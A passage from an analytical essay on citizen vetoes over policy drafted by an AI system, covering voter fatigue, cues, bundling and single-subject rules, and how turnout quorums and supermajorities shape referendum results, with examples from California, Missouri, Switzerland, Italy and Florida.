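Voters who had already made more decisions were more likely to leave a question blank, choose the status quo or pick the first candidate listed. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that without this choice fatigue, abstentions would fall by 8 percent, and 6 percent of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing. Nicholson similarly counts 8 of 124 statewide propositions decided by margins small enough that fatigue could have changed the result.

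Californians rejected a little over 40 percent of statewide measures between 1912 and 2014, according to KCET's *With 17 props on the ballot will voters just say no*. If the San Diego estimate held for all of these measures, fatigue would have defeated six percent of them, or roughly one in seven of those that failed, though not all of those defeats would be false vetoes.

If removing fatigue would reduce roll-off by only 8 percent, most of it must have other causes. One is lack of interest. Capitol Weekly reported that in 2004, 18 percent of California's voters skipped an obscure measure on local government finance, but only 6 percent skipped the better-known measure on prison sentences that came after it on the ballot.

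Roll-off can still favour one side. In November 2024, Oakland voters decided whether to remove their district attorney and whether to remove their mayor. Many of the district attorney's supporters left the mayoral question blank, and the mayor did worse. SCOCAblog's *The downballot roll-off effect in action* attributes this at least partly to the mayor's lower position on the ballot.

### Position or length?

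Matsusaka (2016) compared ballot measures in California and Texas and found that a measure's position on the ballot had no overall effect on approval, but that longer ballots had lower approval. KCET's figures suggest that the effect of length is small. California voters rejected 42 percent of measures on ballots with 13 or fewer measures and 44 percent on longer ballots.

These results are compatible with choice fatigue in San Diego. A voter who sees 30 questions may decide at the outset not to spend long on any of them. This would hurt the first measure as much as the last, so approval would depend on the ballot's length but not on a measure's position. Matsusaka could also easily have missed a small disadvantage from appearing late, because he compared different measures at different positions and some measures are far more popular than others. Augenblick and Nicholson compared votes on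 the same measure. Long ballots might also contain weaker measures, which would lower approval even if nobody was tired.

If the ballot's length is the main problem, taking other measures off it would help more than moving the road charge to the top, which would make little difference.

### Why most people won't study 200 proposals

Even a voter who isn't tired has little to gain from an hour of study. Suppose the road charge is worth €200 a year to a bus passenger, and her vote has a one-in-100,000 chance of deciding the result. Learning enough to vote correctly is then worth about a fifth of a cent a year to her. The economist Anthony Downs called the decision not to bother *rational ignorance*. People who do read the leaflet are usually motivated by interest or duty, and neither will increase tenfold when an AI system writes ten times as many proposals.

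Voters seem to be more attentive when more is at stake. Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, studied 23,000 local elections in California, where a lottery determines the order of candidates on the ballot. Being listed first gained a candidate 1.5 percentage points on average, with almost no gain in races for mayor but up to 4 points in races for obscure posts such as finance officer. If people treat policies the same way, they will examine the road charge but barely glance at the rules for advertising at bus stops.

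Uninformed voters do less damage when their mistakes cancel out. If 10 percent of voters have studied a good proposal and vote "Yes", and the rest split evenly, it passes with 55 percent. But if the rest lean towards "No", they can outvote the people who studied it.

| Voters who have studied the scheme | Share of the others who must vote "Yes" for it to pass |
|---|---|
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 44.4% |
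| 1% | 49.5% |

If citizens had to judge ten times as many proposals, and the share of voters informed about each one fell from 10 percent to 1 percent as a result, even a slight lean towards "No" among the other voters would defeat a good scheme. A bad scheme would pass if those voters leaned slightly towards "Yes", perhaps because officials recommended it.

### Borrowing someone else's judgement

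Voters who haven't studied a proposal can follow a *cue*, such as a recommendation from a party or group whose interests they know. In 1988, Californians voted on five competing insurance reforms, and Arthur Lupia surveyed voters as they left the polls. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), he reports that people who knew little about the reforms but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed people, while those who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

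Cues let a resident cover many more proposals in her 20 hours. If looking up a trusted party's recommendation takes two minutes, she can check all 200 proposals in under seven hours and still have time to study 13 of them for an hour each, though she has to identify the 13 that most need it.

Somebody still has to read the other 187. A large party could assign staff or its own AI system, but a volunteer residents' association might not manage it. Some parties also stay silent, as the Democrats did on California's casino betting measure. However, Stutzer and colleagues note that frequent votes give people more chances to learn whose advice is reliable.

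The label "drafted by AI" would be a poor cue for voters. The voters in Lupia's study could infer something from the insurance industry's support because they knew what insurers wanted. A resident can't infer who will gain from a road charge just from knowing that an AI system wrote it. The officials who chose the system's goal are a better cue, if the ballot names them.

Clear language helps people read faster, but it can also win votes for a bad proposal, which an AI system can describe as simply as a good one. In a 2022 study of 240 registered voters in Ohio, summarised by The Journalist's Resource, people who knew little about a measure were more likely to say "Yes" if its wording was simple.

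### When anyone can launch a measure

Campaigners will have AI systems too, not just city officials. The political scientist David Altman expects generative AI to make citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent. Campaigners used to need lawyers to draft a measure that could survive a court challenge, Altman writes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), but now one person with an AI subscription can get a draft in seconds. AI can also write a different argument for each voter and direct volunteers to the people most likely to sign a petition. Altman fears that voters will have more measures to decide and less shared debate about each one.

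His article is a forecast and does not count the measures AI has added. In early December 2025, 249 American initiative campaigns were collecting signatures and 56 measures had already qualified for the 2026 ballots, according to the Ballot Initiative Strategy Center's *December 2025 Hot Sheet* (2025), but neither figure shows what AI contributed. Drafting is only one of a campaign's costs. New America's *The economics of direct democracy* finds that money matters especially for getting onto the ballot, so cheap drafts may add few measures where campaigns still have to pay people to collect signatures.

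Officials who can put drafts straight to a vote don't face that cost. If AI cut the time needed to make a law by 70 percent, as one forecast for the United Arab Emirates suggests, the same staff could produce more than three times as many laws.

### Fewer votes, different mistakes

Besides grouping proposals into packages, the city could hold votes only when enough residents ask for one. In Switzerland's optional referendum, opponents of a new federal law have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures. If residents challenged 10 of 200 drafts, they could spend two hours on each. The other 190 would take effect without a vote, including any harmful ones whose victims were too scattered or too busy to organise. A well-organised group such as the drivers' association could also force a vote on every good road charge, exposing each one to a false veto. If Altman is right about AI and signatures,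 the number of petitions would rise. The city could respond by requiring more signatures, but volunteers would probably find these harder to collect than professional campaigners would.

Another option is a panel of randomly chosen residents who read every draft and send only the doubtful ones to a vote. Reading 200 drafts a year at an hour each would take each member five weeks of full-time work. If 55 percent of residents would reject a scheme after studying it, a majority of a 25-member panel would still, by chance, approve it about 31 percent of the time. With 101 members, the figure falls to about 16 percent.

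The city could instead hold a vote whenever 9 of the 25 members object. The panel would miss that scheme less than 2 percent of the time, but it would call an unnecessary vote on about a third of the schemes that only 30 percent of residents would reject. These figures hold only if members judge independently. In a real discussion, a slanted briefing could sway all of them at once.

A panel could also advise voters without deciding what they vote on. Swissinfo's *Are direct democracy and civic rights just ‘nice to haves’?* describes citizens' juries that write neutral guidance for voters, with a trial planned in the Swiss town of Sion. Guidance like this saves reading time, but if most voters rely on the same document, they will repeat any mistake in it.

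Spreading votes over the year reduces fatigue but does not give residents more time. With 12 polling days, they would face about 17 of the 200 proposals at a time, as many as the state measures Californians voted on in 2016, and would still have six minutes for each. Days without a prominent measure may also attract few voters. Labud and colleagues report that turnout was 38 percent on 9 February 2025, when the Swiss had a single federal measure to decide. Low turnout gives more weight to groups with a strong interest in the result.

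Altman proposes a compulsory cooling-off period after a measure qualifies and before the vote, so that opponents have time to respond. This would improve the debate but delay good measures along with bad ones. The city could also hold four polling days a year with five proposals on each, which would give residents their full hour per proposal. But if the AI system kept writing 200 drafts a year, the queue would grow by 180 each year. Officials would have to choose which drafts went first, and a good road charge could wait for years.

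## Should citizens vote on single measures or packages?

The road-pricing city could cut its 200 votes a year to 20 by putting ten drafts in each package. Besides saving attention, packages allow compromise, because someone who loses from one part can gain from another. But residents could no longer reject one draft without rejecting the other nine, and officials could slip an unpopular draft in among popular ones.

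### Identical votes, opposite results

Suppose a city has three voters and two measures to decide, a tram stop (A) and a swimming pool (B). Each number is the amount a voter gains or loses from a measure.

| | A | B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Voter 2 | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Voter 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Result | Fails 2–1 | Fails 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

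If the city holds separate votes, both measures fail, although each has a total value of +1. These are two false vetoes. Both measures pass if the city holds one vote on them as a package.

Now suppose voter 3 lives beside both building sites and loses 4 from each measure instead of 1. Each measure now has a total value of −2, so voters are right to reject both when they vote on them separately. But the package still passes by 2 to 1, with a total value of −4. Everyone votes as before, and ballots don't record how much each person stands to gain or lose, so no one can distinguish the two cases from the results alone.

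*Logrolling* means combining measures that would fail separately into a package that passes. *Some Skepticism About the "Separable Preferences" Approach to the Single Subject Rule* (Hasen and Matsusaka, 2010) uses an example like the one in the first table to argue that logrolling can benefit society. Cooter and Gilbert accept this in *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka* (2010), but think the average logroll in a popular vote probably does harm. People who can bargain easily tend to reach deals that are good for all of them, but tens of thousands of voters can't bargain with each other, and whoever writes the package does not represent them.

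Neither side measured the average effect. If voter 3 loses *L* on each measure, the package is worth 4 − 2*L*, so packages of this kind are beneficial on average if the average *L* is below 2. An AI system could change that average because it could test thousands of combinations. If officials asked it for packages that 51 percent would accept, nothing in the request would limit the losses of the other 49 percent, whereas a request for the largest total benefit would favor packages like the one in the table.

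*Riding* means attaching an unpopular measure to a popular one. Suppose a bus plan is worth €100 to each resident, and officials attach a parking company's overpriced contract, which costs each resident €60. The package is worth €40 to each resident, so they sensibly approve it. If they voted on the two measures separately, they would reject the contract and keep the full €100. Gilbert (2005) considers riding a greater threat than logrolling, which he thinks is not necessarily harmful.

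### When the answer to one question depends on another

Separate votes work best when people can decide on each measure without knowing what happens to the others, but often they can't. A resident may want more buses only if the road charge passes, because otherwise the city would have to cut school budgets to pay for them. Her preferences are then *non-separable*. Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats (2011), in *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections*, show with a mathematical model that concern about cost can be enough to make preferences non-separable.

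If buses and the charge are separate questions on the same ballot, a voter has to guess whether the charge will pass when she votes on the buses. *Combinatorial Voting* (Ahn and Oliveros, 2010) points out that she should guess what would happen to the charge if her vote decided the bus question, since otherwise her vote on the buses makes no difference. Few people are likely to reason that way.

Separate votes can even produce the outcome that everybody likes least. Suppose the city can comfortably afford two of three projects. A third of residents want each possible pair, and all of them would rather build nothing than pay the taxes needed for all three. Each project then has the support of two-thirds of residents, so all three can pass if residents vote on them separately.

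| | Tram line | Pool | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resident B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resident C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Passes |

If a city votes separately on three projects and each resident supports only their favourite pair, all three can pass. Lacy and Niou (2000) show in *A Problem with Referendums* that separate majority votes can produce the outcome every voter likes least. Separate votes can also fail to select a combination that would have beaten every other in a head-to-head vote.

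Voting on one project at a time would solve this problem. Once the tram line and pool had passed, all three residents would reject the library. Lacy and Niou find that sequential voting and vote-trading both prevent results that everyone dislikes, but that these methods suit legislatures better than referendums. Holding three polling days instead of one would also delay the projects.

The table also illustrates the *paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998). "Yes" wins on all three projects, although nobody voted "Yes" to all three. Brams and colleagues found a real case in Los Angeles County, where about 1.8 million people voted on 28 state propositions in 1990 and none of them voted for the combination that won in the county. There are about 268 million ways to answer 28 yes-or-no questions, so this is less surprising than it sounds.

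Three of those propositions, all on borrowing for environmental projects, are a better test. The county's majorities approved the first and third and rejected the second, but fewer than 6 percent of voters had chosen that combination, which ranked fifth of the eight possible combinations. Twenty-six percent had voted for all three measures and 25 percent against all three.

A winning combination that nobody chose may still be a reasonable compromise. If the three residents judged each project separately, and money were not a constraint, each would get the result they wanted on two of the three. The paradox is mainly a concern when the measures depend on one another, and vote counts can't show whether they do.

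### Rules against packages

Many American states limit packages by law. In *The Single-Subject Rule*, Briffault counts 43 state constitutions that restrict each legislative act to one subject, and states often apply a similar rule to citizen initiatives.

It is hard to decide what counts as a single subject, since buses and a road charge could be grouped as "transport" or separated as "public services" and "taxation". Marshfield (2026), in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, describes how Florida's Supreme Court rejected an initiative to restore the Everglades wetlands at the sugar industry's expense. The court reasoned that many voters might want the restoration without thinking it fair for one industry to pay for all of it. Separate questions would have let those voters support the restoration and oppose the way it was funded, but they might also have produced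 an unfunded restoration plan.

Cooter and Gilbert propose to define a subject by what voters think. A court would ask whether most voters could decide on one part without knowing whether the other would pass. If so, the parts would need separate votes; otherwise, they could stay together. The road charge and its buses would probably count as one subject. The tram stop and swimming pool in the first example would not, because each voter's opinion of one doesn't depend on the other. The test would therefore block both the harmful package and the beneficial one.

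Hasen and Matsusaka also doubt that courts could apply the test neutrally. Judges would have to rely on polls, which campaigners could influence through question wording or advertising. Cooter and Gilbert reply that existing tests are even more subjective, and that a clearer one would help sponsors avoid lawsuits.

Judges' own politics seem to influence their rulings under the existing tests. *Judges’ Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases* (2011) summarises Matsusaka and Hasen's study of 765 votes by appeal judges in 154 cases from five states. They classed a judge as agreeing with an initiative if the judge was a Democrat and the measure was liberal, or if the judge was a Republican and the measure was conservative.

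| How courts enforce the rule | Votes to uphold when the judge agreed | Votes to uphold when the judge disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly (Colorado, Florida, Oregon) | 83% | 41% |
| Loosely (California, Washington) | 88% | 81% |

The pattern held after adjusting for the measure's length, the court's level and how soon the judge faced election. Five states are too few to rule out other differences between the strict and loose groups as the cause, but a 42-point gap is hard to dismiss.

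The law still influences judges' decisions. Gilbert (2011), in *Does Law Matter?*, used surveys to estimate how many subjects each proposition contained. Judges were 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the proposition with the most subjects than in the one with the fewest. He too found that ideology mattered, especially when the law was unclear.

Marshfield thinks strict courts also mistake ordinary compromises for logrolls. Suppose 10 percent of residents want a road charge all day, 41 percent want one only at rush hour, and 49 percent want none. A rush-hour charge passes with 51 percent because the first group prefers it to no charge. A strict court might object that the first group had to accept a limit they did not want, but any policy short of someone's ideal would fail that standard. When a measure does have separate parts, Marshfield suggests courts split it into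 several questions instead of removing it from the ballot.

Splitting a package after the vote is also risky. Hasen and Matsusaka warn that sponsors could add a popular part to win approval and then rely on a court to remove it.

### Missouri and Switzerland

In 2024, Missouri's voters added abortion rights to the state constitution. The legislature responded with an amendment that would repeal those rights, allow abortion in limited circumstances, and ban gender-transition treatment for minors. A doctor sued, partly on the ground that the amendment covered two subjects. Two courts rejected that argument, according to a case summary by the League of Women Voters, which had supported her. The appeal judges reasoned that gender-transition treatment can affect the ability to reproduce and so may be connected with reproductive health care, Salina Post (2025) reported. Abortion rights groups accused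 legislators of adding the treatment ban to attract votes.

The appeal court rewrote the ballot summary because earlier versions had not told voters clearly enough what they would be repealing. Voters rejected the amendment in November 2026 (Rosenbaum, 2026, *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban*). Missouri already banned the treatment for minors by ordinary law, so people who supported that ban could vote "No" without immediately losing it. This would have made adding the ban to the amendment less effective at winning votes. We can't tell from the result how either part would have done alone.

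The same rule nearly kept a citizens' initiative off the same ballot. The initiative proposed requiring the support of 80 percent of legislators to change voter-approved laws, along with other protections for the initiative process. A judge ruled against it in August after the state argued that it joined disparate topics (Lieb, 2026, *Missouri court rejects petition proposing protections for laws passed by citizen initiative*). The state's Supreme Court put it back on the ballot two weeks later (Kroesen, 2026, *Missouri Supreme Court Orders Initiative Petition Back on November Ballot*), and voters approved it (Spoerre, 2026, *Missourians rejected another abortion ban. Republicans say they’re not giving up yet*). A layperson might well think that rules about initiatives are more closely related than abortion and gender transition.

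Switzerland has a similar principle called *unity of matter*, which requires the parts of a popular initiative to have a real connection. Parliament decides whether federal initiatives comply and rarely rejects one, but in 1995 it rejected an initiative to halve military spending and use the savings for peace policy and social welfare. Cooter and Gilbert's test might have allowed that initiative, since some people would support the cut only if they knew where the money would go.

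Parliament has been more lenient with its own packages. Swiss voters rejected a corporate tax reform in February 2017, with 59 percent against, and a pension reform that September, with 53 percent against. Parliament then put a revised tax reform and about 2 billion francs a year of extra pension funding into a single law. Critics said the two parts were unrelated, but 66 percent of voters approved the law in 2019. This looks like a real example of the pattern in the first table, although both parts had changed since 2017, so packaging can't fully explain the different result.

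### Vetoing one line at a time

An *item veto* is the power to strike out part of a bill and let the rest become law. Governors in 44 American states have one, usually for spending bills. Congress gave the president a version in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck it down two years later.

Item vetoes, which supporters expected to reduce wasteful spending, had little long-run effect on American states' budgets, according to a 1988 study by the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin. The study found that the power could matter in some political circumstances, such as when a governor faced a legislature controlled by the other party. Legislators can adapt to an item veto, and a governor may want different spending rather than less. Total spending is also a poor measure of whether citizens are better off, since a governor can veto money for a useful clinic as well as for an unneeded road.

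A citizen veto over individual items can also break up good compromises. If voters 1 and 2 agreed to support each other's projects, majorities could strike out both. With non-separable measures, voters could keep the extra buses and remove the charge meant to pay for them.

A veto over individual words or clauses can let its holder write new policy. In 2023, Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, removed words and digits from a budget that allowed schools to raise more money for two years, so that the remaining text allowed yearly increases until 2425. The state's Supreme Court upheld this in 2025. In the road-pricing city, residents who could strike out individual phrases might delete "except for disabled drivers" and create a harsher charge than anyone had proposed. Citizens should therefore be able to veto only whole measures that can work without the rest of the package.

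### Where to divide a proposal

Vetoes on single measures do less harm to outcomes than vetoes on whole packages when they remove riders and leave the useful parts working. They do more harm when they leave a service without funding or undo a trade that benefits citizens overall. The city should therefore hold one vote on the road charge and the buses it funds, and a separate vote on the parking contract.

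That separate vote could backfire if officials refused to propose the bus plan without the contract. Residents gain €40 each from the package and €100 from the buses alone. Splitting the two is worthwhile on average only if officials are more than 40 percent likely to still propose the buses. That chance should be higher if other people can also draft a bus plan.

A logroll is harder to judge, because its value depends on how much people like voter 3 would lose. The city could have an independent body publish estimates of how much different groups would gain or lose from each part. It could keep the parts in one vote if the losses were small, and require separate votes if they were large and officials offered no compensation. The decision would then depend more on the estimates than on anyone's definition of a subject, so officials should not make the estimates themselves.

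## Do turnout quorums and supermajorities improve a veto?

Once the city has decided what goes on the ballot, it needs a rule for which side wins. If a simple majority is enough and only 22 percent of residents vote, 12 percent could impose a road charge that the other 10 percent voted against. Many governments guard against this with a threshold.

A *turnout quorum*, or participation quorum, makes a vote valid only if a minimum share of registered voters, typically half, takes part. An *approval quorum* requires a majority of the votes cast and "Yes" votes from a minimum share of all registered voters, commonly 25 to 40 percent. A *supermajority* rule requires a larger share of the votes cast than a simple majority, such as 60 percent, regardless of turnout.

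*What are the best quorum rules?* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2019) lists three reasons people give for quorums. A result may lack legitimacy if few people vote, an energetic minority may defeat a passive majority, and some decisions, such as those on sovereignty, may need a broad consensus. The third reason is also the usual argument for a supermajority.

The rules can disagree about the same ballots. Here a city with 100 registered voters decides on a road charge.

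| Votes cast | Simple majority | 50% turnout quorum | 30% approval quorum | 60% supermajority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 "Yes", 15 "No" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 40 "Yes", 9 "No" | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 28 "Yes", 20 "No" | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 45 "Yes", 35 "No" | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

### Winning by staying at home

The first two rows differ only in whether six of the opponents vote. If all 15 opponents vote, turnout is 55 and the charge passes, but if six stay at home, turnout falls to 49 and the vote is void. If all opponents boycott the vote, supporters need 50 votes, so the turnout quorum works like a 50 percent approval quorum.

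A boycott can also backfire. Suppose 45 residents want the charge and 50 oppose it. If 44 opponents stay at home and the other six vote out of habit, turnout is 51, which meets the quorum, and the charge passes by 45 to 6 even though more residents oppose it than want it. Maniquet and Morelli (2013) show in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* that a turnout quorum can block changes that a majority wants and let through changes that a majority opposes.

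Boycotts also weaken the secret ballot. If nearly every opponent stays away, anyone seen at the polling station is probably voting "Yes", so an employer or neighbour can guess how people voted by watching who goes in. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, warn that this allows undemocratic social and political pressure.

### How a quorum can lower turnout

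The effect of a turnout quorum depends on what the campaigns do, though its supporters hope it will encourage voting. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models two campaigns that spend money to bring out their own supporters. Neither campaign knows how public opinion is split, and every split is equally likely. In the paper's numerical example, winning is worth 4 to each side, and a campaign that spends *x* brings out a share 1 − e^(−*x*) of its supporters.

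| Turnout quorum | Opponents spend | Supporters spend | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Without a quorum, expected turnout is 50 percent. With a 40 percent quorum, opponents stop campaigning and expected turnout falls to 35 percent. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the *quorum paradox*. The last row is extreme because the example assumes that nobody votes unless a campaign persuades them to.

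The second row shows that a quorum doesn't always help the status quo. Opponents still prefer to spend nothing, because they save 0.69 and give up a chance of winning worth less than 0.4. To get 40 percent turnout without triggering the paradox, the law in this example should require only about 12 percent.

Oregon, which from 1997 required 50 percent turnout for local property-tax measures, gives some idea of how often abstention decides a vote. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 measures, of which 141 failed because of the quorum. Half of those would have passed even if just enough extra people had turned out to meet the quorum and all had voted "No". Opponents of these measures won by not voting, but we can't tell from the figures how many abstained on purpose.

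National votes also fit the theory. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, studied every referendum held between 1970 and 2007 in countries that now belong to the EU, and found that turnout quorums raised abstention by more than ten percentage points. Some of that increase could instead be due to other differences between countries with and without quorums.

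### Counting "Yes" votes instead

An approval quorum removes the worst incentive created by a turnout quorum, because a "No" vote can never help a proposal reach an approval quorum. Maniquet and Morelli conclude that it works better than a turnout quorum even for a government that cares mainly about participation. Their model assumes that voting takes no time or effort. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023) drop this assumption in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, and most of the difference disappears. Under either rule, opponents who expect the "Yes" side to miss the quorum have no reason to vote.

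In Weimar Germany, certain measures needed the support of a majority of all eligible voters. Referendums in 1926 and 1929 failed under this rule, although more than 93 percent of votes were in favour. Opponents can stay at home as safely under a very high approval quorum as under a turnout quorum.

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues compared the rules in a laboratory with 216 Heidelberg students. Groups of nine chose between the status quo and a change, with each student randomly assigned to one side. Voting cost up to 100 points, and winning was worth 425. Students also got 25 points for voting, to represent a sense of civic duty. The researchers included a *rejection quorum*, under which four "No" votes blocked the change even if five people voted "Yes". One can work out from their results how often the smaller side would win.

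| Rule | 6 against, 3 for | 5 against, 4 for | 4 against, 5 for | 3 against, 6 for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quorum | 11% | 34% | 34% | 11% |
| Turnout quorum (4 votes) | 16% | 39% | 38% | 22% |
| Approval quorum (3 "Yes" votes) | 7% | 30% | 38% | 15% |
| Rejection quorum (4 "No" votes) | 4% | 19% | 52% | 20% |

The turnout quorum made the smaller side more likely to win in every column. The other two quorums made unpopular changes less likely to pass but also made popular ones more likely to fail, a trade-off some people might accept. In an earlier experiment without the reward for civic duty, approval quorums also increased boycotts. The advantage of approval quorums over turnout quorums therefore seems to depend on how many people would vote anyway.

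### Majorities that didn't count

Of the 186 majorities for change among Fisher and Renwick's 268 national referendums, only 106 took effect. Thresholds voided the other 80.

| Who started the vote | Referendums | Majority for change | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 109 | 83 | 22 |
| Others | 159 | 103 | 84 |
| All | 268 | 186 | 106 |

Citizen-initiated votes account for 61 of the 80 voided majorities, partly because opponents of a citizens' measure often have a quorum to exploit.

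Not all 80 can be counted as false vetoes. If opponents stay home because that is the easiest way to win, a 90 percent "Yes" is weak evidence of what the public wants. Fisher and Renwick conclude only that voters support change in between 40 and 69 percent of referendums.

### Italy's repeal votes

Italian citizens can force a vote on repealing all or part of an existing law. A "Yes" is a vote for repeal, so it acts as a veto. The result counts only if more than half of registered voters take part.

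In Italy's 1999 referendum, 91.5 percent voted to abolish the lower-house seats that parties won by proportional representation, but turnout was 49.6 percent, about 200,000 people short of the 50 percent quorum. Fisher and Renwick note that the register was out of date and included many people who had died, so true turnout may have been above half. More than 40 percent of registered voters voted "Yes", which would have met most approval quorums.

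Other votes missed the quorum by much more. In 2005, when Catholic bishops urged people to abstain from votes on fertility treatment and embryo research, turnout was about 25 percent. Poggi (2025) finds only one exception to the run of void results from 1997 to 2022, a 2011 vote on public water services in which turnout reached 54.8 percent. Articolotre's *Referendum abrogativo* (2026) attributes the void results mainly to organised abstention, but also to technical questions and too many votes in a few years.

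Italians voted on five more questions in June 2025. Four concerned labour law, and the fifth would have cut the period of residence that non-EU adults need before applying for citizenship from ten years to five. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni encouraged people not to vote, according to the Deutsche Welle report *Italy* (Shelton, 2025). Turnout was 30.6 percent, so all five votes were void. Before counting finished, Il Sole 24 Ore reported 87 to 89 percent in favour on the labour questions and 65 percent on citizenship.

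The boycott may not have changed these results. On the labour questions, the "Yes" votes came from roughly 27 percent of the electorate. If fewer than 23 percent had voted "No", turnout would still have missed the quorum. If more than 27 percent had, "No" would have won. Voting would have hurt the opponents only between those figures, but abstaining was safe in every case, so they had no reason to take that risk.

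Italy makes it easier for voters to stop a constitutional amendment than to repeal an ordinary law, because a referendum on an amendment has no turnout quorum. In March 2026, voters rejected a reform of the judiciary with 53.75 percent against, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice*. Without a quorum, both sides had a reason to campaign, and more than 27 million people voted, over half the electorate. The subject was also more prominent than those of the 2025 referendums, so the lack of a quorum doesn't fully explain the higher turnout.

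Attempts to change the turnout quorum have so far failed, and it was still in force in November 2026. In February 2019, the lower house approved at first reading a rule that would have replaced it with a requirement for "Yes" votes from more than a quarter of the electorate (Camera dei deputati, 2019), but the rule never became law. *Modifica all'articolo 75, quarto comma, della Costituzione* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025), a citizens' bill that reached the upper house in November 2025, would abolish the quorum altogether. *Modifica dell'articolo 75 della Costituzione* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025), a proposal by a senator from the governing coalition, would make repeal votes harder to call by requiring more signatures.

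### What a supermajority trades

Under a 60 percent rule, every "No" vote cancels one and a half "Yes" votes, so opponents gain by turning out. Herrera and Mattozzi show that no supermajority rule always has the same effect as a given turnout quorum, because the quorum's effect depends on how much the campaigns care about winning.

Requiring a supermajority to approve a policy makes both correct and false vetoes more likely. If support for good road schemes is spread evenly from 45 to 75 percent of the vote, and support for bad ones from 30 to 60 percent, raising the approval threshold above 50 percent blocks more of both.

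| "Yes" votes needed | Good schemes that fail | Bad schemes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 33% |
| 55% | 33% | 17% |
| 60% | 50% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 percent stops another third of the good schemes and another third of the bad ones. If a good scheme brings residents €10 million and a bad one costs them €15 million, the stricter rule leaves residents better off only when fewer than three in five proposals are good. This result depends heavily on the vote shares, which are invented. If voters could hardly tell good schemes from bad, a higher threshold would mostly reduce the number of schemes.

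Florida has required 60 percent of the vote to amend its constitution since 2006. Voters adopted that rule with 57.8 percent, less than it requires. Several amendments have since failed despite winning majorities.

| Year | Amendment | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Medical marijuana | 57.6% |
| 2016 | Solar power rules backed by electricity companies | 50.8% |
| 2020 | Primary elections open to all voters | 57.0% |
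| 2024 | Abortion rights | 57.2% |
| 2024 | Recreational marijuana | 55.9% |

The medical marijuana proposal returned in 2016 with tighter drafting and won 71 percent, so the rule delayed its supporters by two years and may have improved the text. The solar amendment is the best example for defenders of the rule. Critics said it sounded friendly to solar but contained limits on rooftop solar, and it would have entered the constitution under a simple-majority rule.

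The abortion vote shows how much the effect of a supermajority rule depends on the reversion point. Although 57 percent of voters supported the measure, its defeat left in place a ban after about six weeks of pregnancy, which legislators had passed by simple majority. A constitution should perhaps be harder to change than a statute, but here the higher threshold also protected a statute from a majority of voters.

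### Approving a scheme or vetoing it

All these thresholds protect the outcome that takes effect when a vote falls short of them. That outcome is the status quo if the road charge needs voters' approval, but it is the charge itself if the charge takes effect unless voters reject it.

| Votes cast | Approval needs 50% turnout | Veto needs 50% turnout | Veto needs "No" votes from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
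| 30 "Yes", 12 "No" | Charge fails | Charge takes effect | Charge takes effect |
| 12 "Yes", 30 "No" | Charge fails | Charge takes effect | Charge fails |

In the middle column, residents reject the charge by 30 to 12, but it still takes effect. Officials who wanted the charge could tell their supporters to stay at home, as Meloni did in 2025. A turnout quorum on a citizen veto therefore favours the proposer, and a city that wants a real veto seems to have little reason to adopt a quorum.

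Between 2015 and 2018, Dutch citizens could force an advisory vote on a new law, with a 30 percent turnout quorum. In 2016, 61 percent of voters opposed an EU agreement with Ukraine, on a turnout of 32.3 percent. The vote would have been void if a fifth of the "Yes" voters had stayed at home, so by taking part they helped the "No" side meet the quorum.

Denmark's rule resembles the one in the last column. Voters can reject certain laws by a majority that includes at least 30 percent of the electorate, as they did with four land laws in 1963. Changing the constitution requires a majority in favour that includes 40 percent of the electorate. Supporters of a law gain nothing by boycotting a vote under the 30 percent rule, because voting for the law can't help its opponents reach the threshold.

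Denmark's threshold of 30 percent of the electorate would be hard to meet in a city that votes often. At the average Swiss turnout of just under 50 percent, "No" would need about 60 percent of the votes to meet it. At 38 percent turnout, as in Switzerland's vote on a single measure in February 2025, it would need 79 percent. If an AI system produced more proposals and fewer people voted on each, the veto would become harder to use under the same rule. With a threshold of 15 percent, any "No" majority would be enough at both levels of turnout.

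## Does the cost grow or shrink as proposals improve?

A veto stops good proposals as well as bad ones, and a stricter voting rule stops more of both, so the value of either depends on how many proposals deserve to pass. If AI systems draft better policies each year and voters keep rejecting them at the same rate, the veto will stop more good policies and fewer bad ones. A simple model shows when the veto starts to do more harm than good.

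### The veto as a filter

Let *p* be the share of proposals that are good. A good proposal that takes effect brings citizens a gain of *G*, and a bad one brings a loss of *L*. Voters reject good proposals at a rate *a* and bad ones at a rate *b*. Leaving out delay and dilution, the average outcome cost per proposal is

*p*·*a*·*G* − (1 − *p*)·*b*·*L*

The first part is the value lost through false vetoes, and the second is the harm that correct vetoes prevent. The two are equal, so the veto breaks even, when

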